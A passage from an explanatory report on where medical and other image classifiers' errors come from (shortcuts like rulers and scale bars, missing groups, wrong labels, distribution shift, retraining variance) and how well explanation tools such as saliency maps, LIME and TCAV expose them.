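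This redundancy makes deletion experiments hard to interpret. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) studied three recent ImageNet classifiers that are right on 82% to 84% of photographs. The researchers removed whole blocks, each containing many units, by replacing a block's output with its average. Removing one block lowered accuracy by only 0.11 to 0.34 points on average. Removing all the blocks of one type lowered it by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the separate losses, because the other blocks had largely made up for the missing one when only one was removed.

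Kousar and Zia also ran a control in which they disturbed the network at the same place and by the same amount, but scrambled the disturbance so that it was unrelated to what the block computed. The damage was almost the same. Most of the small loss from removing a block therefore came from disturbing the network at that point, so it revealed little about what the block does. The result depends on the network's design, though. In two other networks, removing a block could do clearly more harm than the scrambled disturbance, by up to 4.2 points in one of them.

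Researchers see similar compensation in language models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes how later parts of a network adjust when an experimenter deletes an earlier one, so the experimenter can underestimate the deleted part's importance and misjudge what it did. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) concludes that a part's importance depends on which other parts remain. The ABCD program doesn't have this problem, because line 1 adds the same amount to the score whatever the other lines do.

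Sculley and colleagues summarize this kind of entanglement as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They were describing a learning system's inputs, settings and data, where changing one can alter the importance of all the others after retraining. The slogan is too strong for single weights or units, since deleting the bed unit left most classes nearly untouched. Algorithms can now search for the weights behind an error, but a developer still can't tell in advance which classes a change will harm.

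### Would readable units help?

Some of the entanglement may be avoidable. For years, a standard example was a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated things into the same unit when they run short of space. Nick Cammarata, who helped establish that view, rejects it in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and blames ordinary flaws in the network's design. Almost no units in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. In a redesigned network of the same size, trained on the same data, 99% to 100% were. Cammarata calls this explanation a working hypothesis, and what counts as easy to interpret is partly a matter of judgement.

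If Cammarata is right, developers could at least find out what each unit responds to. They still wouldn't have a specification, and the fault could still involve many units. In the ruler network, for example, it is clear what both units respond to, but neither is the faulty one.

Recent work on language models supports this explanation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a unit contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Even so, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many units. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many units a model must keep for each word or word fragment to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units but a larger number. The largest model in Google's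 Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A developer reading such a network would have to look at a great many parts, even though the parts are meaningful.

### Retraining gives a different network

If nobody can find the fault, the team could train the network again. This would produce a different network if the random choices made in training, such as the starting values of the weights, were different.

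D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard ImageNet classifier that differed only in these random choices. The copies were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. Yet two copies gave different answers, on average, to 16% of the test photographs. Their accuracy also varied much more on unfamiliar images. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on such images.

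D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out images like the training images but behave differently on other images. For example, the faulty ruler network and its fully repaired version give identical scores to photographs without rulers. Both would also pass a test in which rulers appeared only beside melanomas. If rulers also appeared only beside melanomas in the training images, training would tend to produce the faulty version, because it gives melanomas beside rulers higher scores.

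The team found signs of the same problem in medicine. They trained ten copies of a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test, by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.007). Two of the copies produced equally reliable scores on every familiar camera but clearly different ones on the new camera.

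The evidence for skin classifiers is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues tested ten copies of a skin-disease classifier on four skin types. The copies varied in accuracy between skin types, but chance could explain the variation for three of the four. For the fourth, type IV on a six-point scale from light to dark, the p-value was 0.03. With four tests, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about one time in nine. D'Amour and colleagues call the finding exploratory.

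Retraining a network can change its output for individual patients. In a larger study, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image, including X-rays and breast ultrasound. For each combination of image type and network design, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. Statistical tests rarely found a difference in accuracy between the copies. But the copies disagreed on some images, ranging from 1.2% of those in one blood cell dataset to 50% in one breast ultrasound dataset.

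Copies of more accurate networks disagreed less. On retinal scans, a larger design raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all the copies agreed rose by about ten percentage points. On X-rays, the larger design improved neither accuracy nor agreement.

If a retrained network identifies a melanoma that the old one missed, the team therefore can't conclude that it has fixed anything. The new network may have started from luckier weights, and it may now misdiagnose a patient whom the old one diagnosed correctly. There were also images that all 50 copies got wrong, and another round of the same training is unlikely to fix those errors.

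### Bugs in the training code

The code that trains a classifier can contain faulty lines. For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues examined 1,059 bug reports, code changes and forum discussions and interviewed 20 researchers and developers. They collected 375 faults of 92 types. Common ones included a missing step in preparing the data, an array of numbers with the wrong dimensions, and an unsuitable number or arrangement of layers.

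Many of these bugs are easy to fix once someone notices them. In a survey of 21 other developers, most of those who had encountered wrongly shaped arrays said these bugs took little effort to identify and fix. But nearly all the developers had also encountered problems with the training data, and 78% of that group said those problems took a lot of effort.

Some bugs produce no error message. One interviewee had loaded images with the colour channels in the wrong position, so the network received the right numbers in the wrong arrangement. The program ran anyway, and the interviewee still didn't understand how. An ordinary program would often crash on such an input, but training can adjust a network's weights to fit almost any input numbers, so the only symptom may be disappointing accuracy.

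Newer studies have extended this work. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) sorts faults from a public collection into Humbatova's categories. The largest group, with 7 of 25 entries, is badly chosen training settings, such as the learning rate. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (2025) covers deep learning software that runs across several machines, and lists the causes of its bugs and common ways to fix them.

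A bug can also make a classifier look better than it is. Developers are supposed to keep all of a patient's images in either the training data or the test data, much as the Stanford team did with its lesions. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) measured the effect of splitting a set of brain scans image by image instead, which can put scans of the same patient in both. Accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 3.1 to 4.7 points higher for two standard network designs. A programmer can find and correct the line that splits the data, and the measured accuracy will then fall to a more realistic figure.

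None of the 92 types in Humbatova's list concerns weights that changed after training. The developers traced their failures to the code, the settings, the data or the hardware, all of which they could inspect. They usually had to retrain the network to benefit from a correction. A team that puts the colour channels in the right place will probably get a more accurate classifier, but some of the remaining errors will affect different patients.

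## Where do a classifier's errors come from?

A classifier can make errors even when its training code is correct, because its weights also depend on the training images and their labels. A classifier for skin lesions, for example, may rely on a cue such as a ruler in the photo instead of signs of the disease. The training set may include few patients from some group, or give the wrong diagnosis for some lesions. A clinic that uses the classifier may also take pictures that differ from the training images. Researchers have traced errors to all of these causes, often by changing one thing in an image and comparing the scores, or by testing a classifier at a new site.

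### How a ruler becomes evidence of cancer

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but is not a sign of what the classifier is meant to recognise. Suppose a team trains a classifier on photographs of 200 melanomas and 800 moles. Rulers appear beside 100 of the melanomas but only 40 of the moles, because doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them. Of the 140 photographs with a ruler, 71% show a melanoma, compared with 12% of the 860 without a ruler.

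Training changes the weights to lower the loss, and a network can lower it by using the ruler alone. A network that gives every photograph a melanoma score of 0.2, the overall share of melanomas, has an average loss of 0.50. One that gives 0.71 to photographs with a ruler and 0.12 to the others has an average loss of 0.39, even though it ignores the lesion. If the team picks its test images at random from the same collection, rulers will be more common in melanoma photographs there too, so the shortcut will also improve the test results.

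In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a shortcut to test how strongly networks would come to depend on it. They pasted a microscope lens into a share of the melanoma images in a public collection and trained a network on the result, repeating this for ten shares from 0% to 90%. As the share rose, more of the network's accuracy depended on the lens. The lens's importance in the final scores rose from about 0% to 43% by the team's own measure, which compares the lens with other artefacts and with the diagnoses themselves.

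The network that had never seen the lens in training responded to it in its early layers, but its later layers filtered it out. In the network trained with a lens in 40% of the melanoma images, information about the lens reached the final scores. A cue can therefore matter even if most pictures of the disease don't contain it.

Real image collections contain several such cues. *CAMEO* (2026) names three that recur in dermoscopic images: rulers, the dark corners that a dermatoscope's lens produces, and the tone of the healthy skin around the lesion.

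### What the Stanford team said about rulers

Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist on the team that built the Stanford skin classifier, said that a ruler in an image made the algorithm more likely to call a lesion cancer, because "images in our dataset that have rulers are more likely to be malignant". He was speaking in *The artificial brain as doctor*, a Dermatology Times interview from the year after the Stanford paper. His account is more modest than the claim in popular retellings that the classifier had learned to detect rulers instead of cancer.

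Novoa offered this as a small example of bias and did not say how many images contained rulers or how much a ruler raised the score. Researchers usually cite *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018) for the story. Novoa co-wrote it, but it is a short reply to two letters about automated diagnosis, not an experiment.

The team's remark about rulers is believable, since the team knew its images and the mechanism is common. But the team said only that the classifier was "more likely" to diagnose cancer when a ler was present, which doesn't mean it detected rulers "instead of cancer". The remark also doesn't show how much of the classifier's measured accuracy came from rulers. The team could have tested this by cropping the rulers out of the test images and comparing the results.

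Yesil Science's *AI model detects melanoma with high accuracy* (September 2026) similarly concludes too much from limited evidence when it describes a new classifier's "reliance on image borders". The classifier, by Baran and Karakoyun, wrongly flagged 52 of 578 benign lesions. For two of those lesions, heat maps of the influential pixels highlighted artefacts near the edge of the picture. That justifies testing whether borders affect the score, but two heat maps don't measure how much the classifier relies on borders.

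### Controlled tests of ink and scale bars

Julia Winkler and colleagues in Heidelberg ran the kind of experiment that the ruler story lacks. They tested Moleanalyzer pro, a commercial classifier, on pictures of the same lesions with and without an added cue, so any change in the score had to come from the cue.

In their first study, published in 2019, Winkler and colleagues examined the violet ink that surgeons use to mark a lesion before removing it. *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021) examined the scale bars that dermatoscopes add to a picture. For this second study, the team digitally added bars from six manufacturers. Both studies used images of 107 moles and 23 melanomas.

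| Images | Melanomas flagged | Moles wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, no ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| 2019, with ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| 2019, ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |
| 2021, no scale bar | 20 | 13 | 0.953 |
| 2021, with scale bar | 20 to 22 | 60 to 107 for four of the six bars | 0.520 and 0.848 for two of the bars |

Ink more than tripled the number of false alarms, and one scale bar made the classifier flag every mole. Neither made it miss significantly more melanomas, though 23 melanomas are too few to rule out a small effect. In practice, the main harm would be unnecessary surgery.

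Four of the bars clearly increased false alarms, but only two clearly lowered the AUC. So at least two bars seem to have raised the scores of moles and melanomas together, which pushed many moles over the threshold but left the order of the scores much the same. A clinic that always used one of those bars might be able to compensate by raising the threshold. With the worst bar, the AUC was 0.520, which is almost the same as guessing, so no threshold would make the classifier useful.

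A shortcut can also make a classifier miss cancers. In one public collection, coloured stickers appear beside many harmless moles but not beside melanomas. When Nauta, Walsh and colleagues pasted such stickers into pictures of malignant lesions, their network classified many of the lesions as benign (*Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, 2022).

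General-purpose models can have the same weakness. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that blue and purple skin markings made one model that accepts both pictures and text more likely to call a lesion malignant. The researchers confirmed this by adding markings to images.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

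The shortcuts that X-ray classifiers learn often come from the way hospitals work. NPR's *How Can Doctors Be Sure A Self-Taught Computer Is Making The Right Diagnosis?* describes a chest X-ray classifier that John Zech, then a medical resident, examined with colleagues. Heat maps showed that it used the edges of the image, which revealed whether the X-ray came from a portable machine. Hospitals use portable machines for inpatients, who are more likely to have pneumonia.

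In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 X-rays from three sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH ones. A network could identify which of these two sources an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time.

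Pneumonia was so much more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays than in the NIH ones that ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would give an AUC of 0.86 for pneumonia. A network trained on X-rays from both sources reached 0.93 on new X-rays from the same sources but only 0.82 on those from Indiana. The network may have used the source of an X-ray as a shortcut, but other differences in Indiana's patients or equipment could also explain the gap. Increasing the imbalance in pneumonia rates between the two training sources improved the results at those sources but not in Indiana, as would be expected if the network used a shortcut.

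An extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers who wanted to train a classifier quickly often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another. Any difference between the collections then predicted the label almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks this way. The AUC was above 0.99 on held-out images from the same collections but fell to about 0.7 on images from other hospitals. Heat maps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The team swapped these markers between images and confirmed that this changed the scores.

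Some shortcuts are signs of treatment. Doctors insert a chest drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a classifier that responds to the drain will find patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025) lists chest drains, side markers and the make of an MRI scanner as shortcuts. It also describes earlier work by the same team in which classifiers for Alzheimer's disease used traces of a patient's sex and race. People can't see these traces in the scans, so a developer would not know what to crop out, unlike with a visible object such as a ruler.

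### The horse and the watermark

The best-known shortcut in animal classification comes from PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs that researchers used for years to compare classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) computed heat maps of the pixels that influenced a classifier when it recognised horses. In many photographs, these pixels were in a corner, where a line of text named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried this text.

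The team then removed the text from some photographs, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the text onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the picture a horse.

This classifier used the Fisher vector, an older method that summarises small patches of an image statistically, rather than a deep neural network. A neural network tested on the same photographs was about as accurate on horses but relied mainly on the animals. Researchers had used the collection for about a decade without noticing the problem, because the test photographs contained the same text as the training ones.

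### Groups missing from the data

A classifier can also fail on a group of patients because it had too few examples to learn from. Training lowers the average loss over all the images, so a small group has little influence on the weights. Suppose 2% of the images show dark skin. A change to the weights that lowers the loss by 1.0 on each of those images lowers the average by only 0.02, while one that lowers the loss by 0.05 on each of the other images lowers it by 0.049. If the two changes conflict, training will favour the second. A test set with the same mix can hide the failure, because accuracy can still be 98% even if the classifier gets every image of dark skin wrong.

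Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues found such a gap in 2022 by building a test set with enough images of dark skin to measure it. The set, called Diverse Dermatology Images, contains 656 photographs of biopsied lesions. About a third show skin of the two darkest types on the six-point skin scale, and about a third show the two lightest. They tested three classifiers, including DeepDerm, which follows the design of the Stanford classifier. The table gives the AUC for telling malignant lesions from benign ones.

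| Classifier | All images | Lightest skin | Darkest skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

At its chosen threshold, DeepDerm detected 69% of the cancers on the lightest skin and 23% of those on the darkest. Each of these groups included fewer than 50 cancers, so the figures are uncertain, but all three classifiers did worse on dark skin. Further training on images from the collection closed much of the gap, which suggests that missing examples had caused it.

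Missing examples don't explain all the results in the table. The three classifiers had AUCs of about 0.9 in earlier tests, so they did much worse than expected on light skin too. The new collection included uncommon diseases and lesions that were hard to diagnose. Dermatologists who judged the photographs by eye were also less accurate on dark skin, so training labels based on their opinions would be wrong more often for patients who were already underrepresented.

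More recent results vary more. Janizek and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Xu in which OpenAI's GPT-4o was about equally good at recognising malignant lesions on light and dark skin. Adding a few example cases to the prompt made it better on dark skin and worse on light skin. Janizek's team saw a similar pattern in OpenFlamingo, a model whose weights are public. The examples changed the results without changing any weights, so a gap in the training data can't be the whole explanation.

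Adding photographs of dark skin may not be enough to fix a classifier. *CAMEO* points out that if one diagnosis appears more often on lighter skin, a classifier can treat the tone of the surrounding skin as evidence for that diagnosis. If most of the added photographs showed harmless moles, for example, the network could learn that dark skin is a sign of a harmless lesion. The training set would need enough examples of each disease on each skin tone.

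### Wrong labels

Training lowers the loss whether or not the labels are correct. Consider a group of melanomas that look alike, of which a share *p* have the label "melanoma" and the rest have the label "benign". If the network gives them all a melanoma score of *s*, the average loss is:

average loss = −*p* ln *s* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*)

This is lowest when *s* equals *p*. If doctors had wrongly labelled six in ten of these melanomas benign, training would push the score towards 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would then miss all such melanomas, including new ones. If the test labels contained the same mistake, most of these misses would count as correct answers.

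Random labelling mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to read handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The networks still read more than 90% of the test digits correctly. Among every 101 training images of a digit, about eleven had the correct label and about ten had each of the wrong ones, and that small difference was enough for the networks to learn from. Doctors' mistakes are rarely spread so evenly, because doctors tend to confuse lesions that look alike.

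In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) measured how common wrong labels are. They trained networks, looked for images where a network confidently disagreed with the label, and asked people to check them. About half of those labels were wrong. Across ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% were wrong in ImageNet's. These figures are minimums because nobody checked most of the labels that the networks agreed with. Larger networks were also more likely than smaller ones to repeat the mistakes in the original labels.

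Animal labels can be even less accurate. For *Bugs in the Data* (2022), Luccioni and Rolnick had ecologists check 13,450 ImageNet photographs of 269 kinds of wild animal. About 12% of the photographs had the wrong label, and for a few kinds of animal the figure was above 90%. Telling similar species apart takes training that most of the original labellers lacked.

No comparable count exists for skin images, because even a biopsy doesn't always settle the diagnosis. Haggenmüller's panel of pathologists changed 38 diagnoses from melanoma to mole or the reverse. That is 4.8% of the lesions, close to the figure for ImageNet, but some of the changes may have been mistakes.

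### New clinics and new places

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a classifier was trained on and the images it is used on. It can make a harmless shortcut harmful. The ruler-only network described earlier would be right fairly often at the hospital that supplied its training photographs. But at a clinic where a nurse puts a ruler beside every lesion, it would give every mole a melanoma score of 0.71.

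Wildlife cameras offer a clear test of distribution shift because each one stays in the same place and photographs whatever walks past. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona used 57,868 pictures from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures from some of the cameras, then tested it on new pictures from those cameras and on pictures from others. It misidentified about 19% of the animals at familiar places and about 41% at new ones. If they had mixed the pictures from all the cameras before splitting them into training and test sets, they would have measured only the lower error rate.

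The background is a likely source of error. If one camera photographs mostly coyotes, a network can learn to associate the rocks and bushes in its view with coyotes. To reduce this effect, the team cropped each picture to the animal. Error rates fell sharply, to about 8% at familiar places and 20% at new ones, but the rate at new places was still more than twice as high. The crops still included some background, and the lighting, the camera angle and the distance to the animal also varied from place to place.

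Skin clinics differ in similar ways, which may partly explain why the commercial classifier in the Queensland study did worse there than in Europe and America. The instrument is one possible source of shift. *Skin Deep Unlearning* reports that networks did better on unfamiliar images when training suppressed differences caused by the imaging instrument. A clinic that replaces its dermatoscope could therefore get different scores for the same moles from the same classifier.

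## Can explanation tools find the cause of an error?

Winkler's team could show that ink and scale bars raised a classifier's scores because they already suspected both. A developer who has a misclassified mole image but no suspected cause doesn't know what to add or crop out. Explanation tools are meant to suggest possible causes by calculating something about the classifier, such as which pixels influenced its score, and presenting it in a form that a person can judge.

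Explanation tools have exposed real shortcuts, including the watermark on the horse photographs. But they have often failed in controlled tests, especially when the person using them didn't know what to look for. Some also produce convincing pictures that have little to do with what the classifier learned. Tools that identify a property, such as a colour or the presence of a ruler, give a developer more to test than tools that only highlight part of the image.

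### How a saliency map is made

A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels that most influenced a classifier's output. The simplest kind uses backpropagation, the calculation that guides training. Here the weights stay fixed, and the calculation continues back to the image to find how much a class's score would change if each pixel value rose slightly:

saliency of a pixel value = size of (change in score per unit change in the pixel value)

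This rate of change is called a gradient. The calculation gives three numbers per pixel, one for each colour, and the map shows only the largest.

Maps made this way look speckled, so many researchers use Grad-CAM, which starts from the responses of the last convolutional layer. In Inception v3, that layer has an eight-by-eight grid of cells, each with 2,048 responses. Grad-CAM weights each kind of response by its average gradient, adds the results in each cell, discards negative totals and stretches the grid over the picture. Each cell corresponds to a square about 37 pixels wide, so the map may show that the lesion mattered but can rarely show which part of it mattered.

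Gradients measure only the effect of tiny changes in the input, so they can mislead. The two-unit ruler network wrongly flagged a harmless mole that had an irregularity of 0.4 and a ruler beside it. The table shows three ways to measure how much each input mattered to that mistake.

| Measure | Irregularity | Ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input's value | 1.6 | 2 |
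| Fall in the score when the input is set to 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Both measures are calculated correctly, but the first ranks irregularity higher and the second, a common variant, ranks the ruler higher. When the same mole is shown without a ruler, adding one raises the score by 0.8, even though the ruler's gradient is −1, which suggests the score would fall. The gradient is misleading here because a whole ruler switches on the unit h1 and a tiny fraction of one does not.

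A saliency map shows which pixels influenced the classifier, but not which property of those pixels mattered. If the map highlights a mole that the classifier labelled a melanoma, the cause could be the mole's colour, border, texture or size, since all of these occupy the same pixels. The map also can't mark a property of the whole picture, such as a pinkish tint, because it has no specific location. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin published two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog. One showed the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they looked almost the same.

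### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known success for explanation tools is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately built a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice, as they explain in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). People often retell this as an accidental discovery.

"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier used a weighted sum of features from a network Google had already trained. On 60 further photographs, it answered "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

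The team then showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, and the other two misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Afterwards the participants saw the same answers with explanations from the team's tool, LIME. LIME divides a picture into patches, hides random selections of them, and fits a simple formula to the resulting changes in the score. The explanation shows only the patches that raised the score most.

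| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped, but the conditions were nearly ideal, because snow fills a large area that a patch can isolate, everyone can recognise it, and the two mistakes already pointed to it. Nearly half of the participants had thought of snow without any help.

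### Maps that barely depend on the weights

A saliency map should change if the network's weights change, since the weights contain everything the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output, and recomputed the maps at each step.

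Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed as the network lost what it had learned. Two popular methods failed: guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, and its combination with Grad-CAM. Both gave nearly the same map after the higher layers had become random. The team noticed that such maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without using any information about classes. A crisp outline of a mole in one of these maps can therefore come from the photograph alone.

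In a second test, the team trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the training images, and again some of the maps hardly changed. A map that passes both tests depends on the weights and the labels, but it may still mark the wrong pixels.

The problem extends beyond saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares it to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found "brain activity" related to emotion because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper lists several families of explanation tools that have given plausible results for networks with random weights. It recommends treating each explanation as a statistical estimate with a margin of uncertainty and testing it against an alternative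 account of the network. A simple version of this test would compare the heat map for a melanoma image with the map an untrained network produces for the same image.

### Looking for a shortcut nobody has named

Adebayo tested whether explanations help people find bugs in two studies with different groups of colleagues. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) gave dog-breed classifiers known defects, including breeds that always appeared against the same kind of background, wrong training labels, and partly random weights. The explanation methods did well on the background bug, as they had with the snow. They could not reliably identify the wrongly labelled training images, and methods like guided backpropagation missed the random weights.

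The team also asked people to judge the classifiers from example pictures, answers and saliency maps. Participants mostly failed to identify the defective classifiers from the maps and relied instead on whether the answers were right. Checking answers is a reasonable way to judge a classifier, but it makes little use of the maps and misses a shortcut that gives right answers on the available pictures.

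*Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) made the task more realistic. The researchers planted shortcuts (a text tag, a stripe and a slight blur of the background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. After confirming that the classifiers relied on these shortcuts, they measured whether explanations would reveal them to a user who didn't know which one to expect. They tried saliency maps, concept tests, and a method that ranks the training images by their influence on an answer.

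None of the tools was reliable under these conditions, and the blur was especially hard to find. Saliency maps also gave false alarms, highlighting the region of a cue even when the classifier didn't use it. These false alarms may be the more serious problem for a developer. For example, a team that saw Yesil Science's two heat maps with highlighted borders might spend weeks removing borders that had never affected the score.

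Saliency maps can also be poor at marking disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of abnormality. Grad-CAM generally matched the outlines best, but all seven methods did worse than a second group of radiologists. The gap was largest for small abnormalities and those with complicated shapes.

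But a map may differ from a radiologist's outline either because it marks pixels the classifier didn't use or because it correctly shows that the classifier used something outside the abnormality, such as a chest drain. The benchmark can't distinguish between these causes, but it does show that a hospital shouldn't treat the highlighted area of a map as the outline of a disease. It doesn't measure whether the maps help or mislead doctors who see them.

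### Directions that stand for a concept

Been Kim and colleagues at Google developed a method that answers a more specific question: does the presence of rulers, say, push the score for melanoma up? They published it in 2018 as TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". The user supplies a set of images that contain the concept and a set that don't. The tool records how the units in one layer respond to each image and finds the direction, in terms of those responses, that best separates the two sets. It then calculates whether a small step in that direction raises the score for a class:

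sensitivity = sum over units of (gradient of the score for the unit × the unit's share of the direction)

The final result is the fraction of images in the class for which the sensitivity is positive.

The ruler network is small enough to do this by hand. Without a ruler, its two units, h1 and h2, respond with 0 and 0.8 to the mole and with 0.2 and 1.2 to the melanoma. With a ruler, they respond with 0.8 and 0 to the mole and with 1.2 and 0.2 to the melanoma. A ruler raises h1 and lowers h2 by equal amounts, so the direction is (1, −1). The score rises by 2 for each increase of 1 in h1 and by 1 for each increase of 1 in h2. The sensitivity is therefore 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1. Because this is positive, the ruler pushes the score towards a flag, the opposite of what the gradient for the ruler-free mole had suggested.

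The images have to be chosen well. If all the ruler photographs showed the melanoma and all the others showed the mole, the direction would be (1.2, −0.6), which mixes the ruler with the lesion's irregularity, and a developer would overestimate how much the ruler matters.

Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on a classifier for diabetic eye disease that often graded mild cases one level too high. TCAV showed that the classifier's score for mild disease rose with tiny bulges in the blood vessels, which doctors associate more with the higher grade. This gave the doctors a specific disagreement with the classifier to examine. The team also ran a small study in which people used saliency maps to judge whether a network relied more on an object or on a caption printed over it. The participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

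TCAV tests only concepts that someone thinks to supply, which explains why concept tests did badly when Adebayo's team kept the shortcut secret. Newer methods reduce this problem by trying many concepts and ranking them. Janizek and colleagues found the effect of coloured skin markings this way.

### Groups of images that fail together

Another approach is to look for groups of similar images that the classifier gets wrong, because what the images have in common may be causing the errors.

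Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, did this by hand with colleagues for a chest X-ray classifier that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.87. He relabelled the positive X-rays by whether they showed a chest drain, the usual treatment. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The classifier worked worst for patients who had not yet been treated and most needed a diagnosis, and readers could not tell this from the overall AUC.

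Algorithms can now search for such groups. Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues published in 2022, uses a model trained on pictures and their captions to place similar images close together. It then looks for clusters in which the classifier makes similar mistakes, and suggests a phrase to describe each one. The team tested it on 1,235 cases in which they already knew which group the classifier handled badly. Domino identified the group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

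A person still has to interpret a list of failing images. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 people 40 groups of images found by two algorithms that search for a classifier's errors, and asked them to describe where the classifier failed. The groups were somewhat more helpful than a simple baseline, but people had trouble forming correct hypotheses from them. For example, the melanomas a classifier misses might all be small, pale and photographed at one clinic, and the grouping doesn't show which of these features causes the errors.

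### Changing the picture until the diagnosis flips

A counterfactual image is a real image altered just enough to change the classifier's prediction. If a generator can alter a picture of a mole classified as benign so that it is classified as malignant, the differences between the two pictures show what the classifier responds to. Unlike a heat map, the pair can reveal changes in colour or texture.

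DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*, the most thorough audit of skin classifiers by explanation tools so far. They examined five classifiers, including DeepDerm and ModelDerm, which had done poorly on dark skin in Daneshjou's test. For each one, they trained a second network to redraw photographs so that the result looked like a real photograph, stayed close to the original, and received a chosen score from the classifier. Dermatologists then compared the redrawn versions and wrote down the differences.

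Some of the differences were signs that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment within the lesion. Others should not affect a diagnosis, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the picture. Colour balance depends on the camera and the lighting, so replacing a lamp in a clinic could change the classifier's results. A saliency map would be unlikely to reveal this effect, because the tint covers the whole picture.

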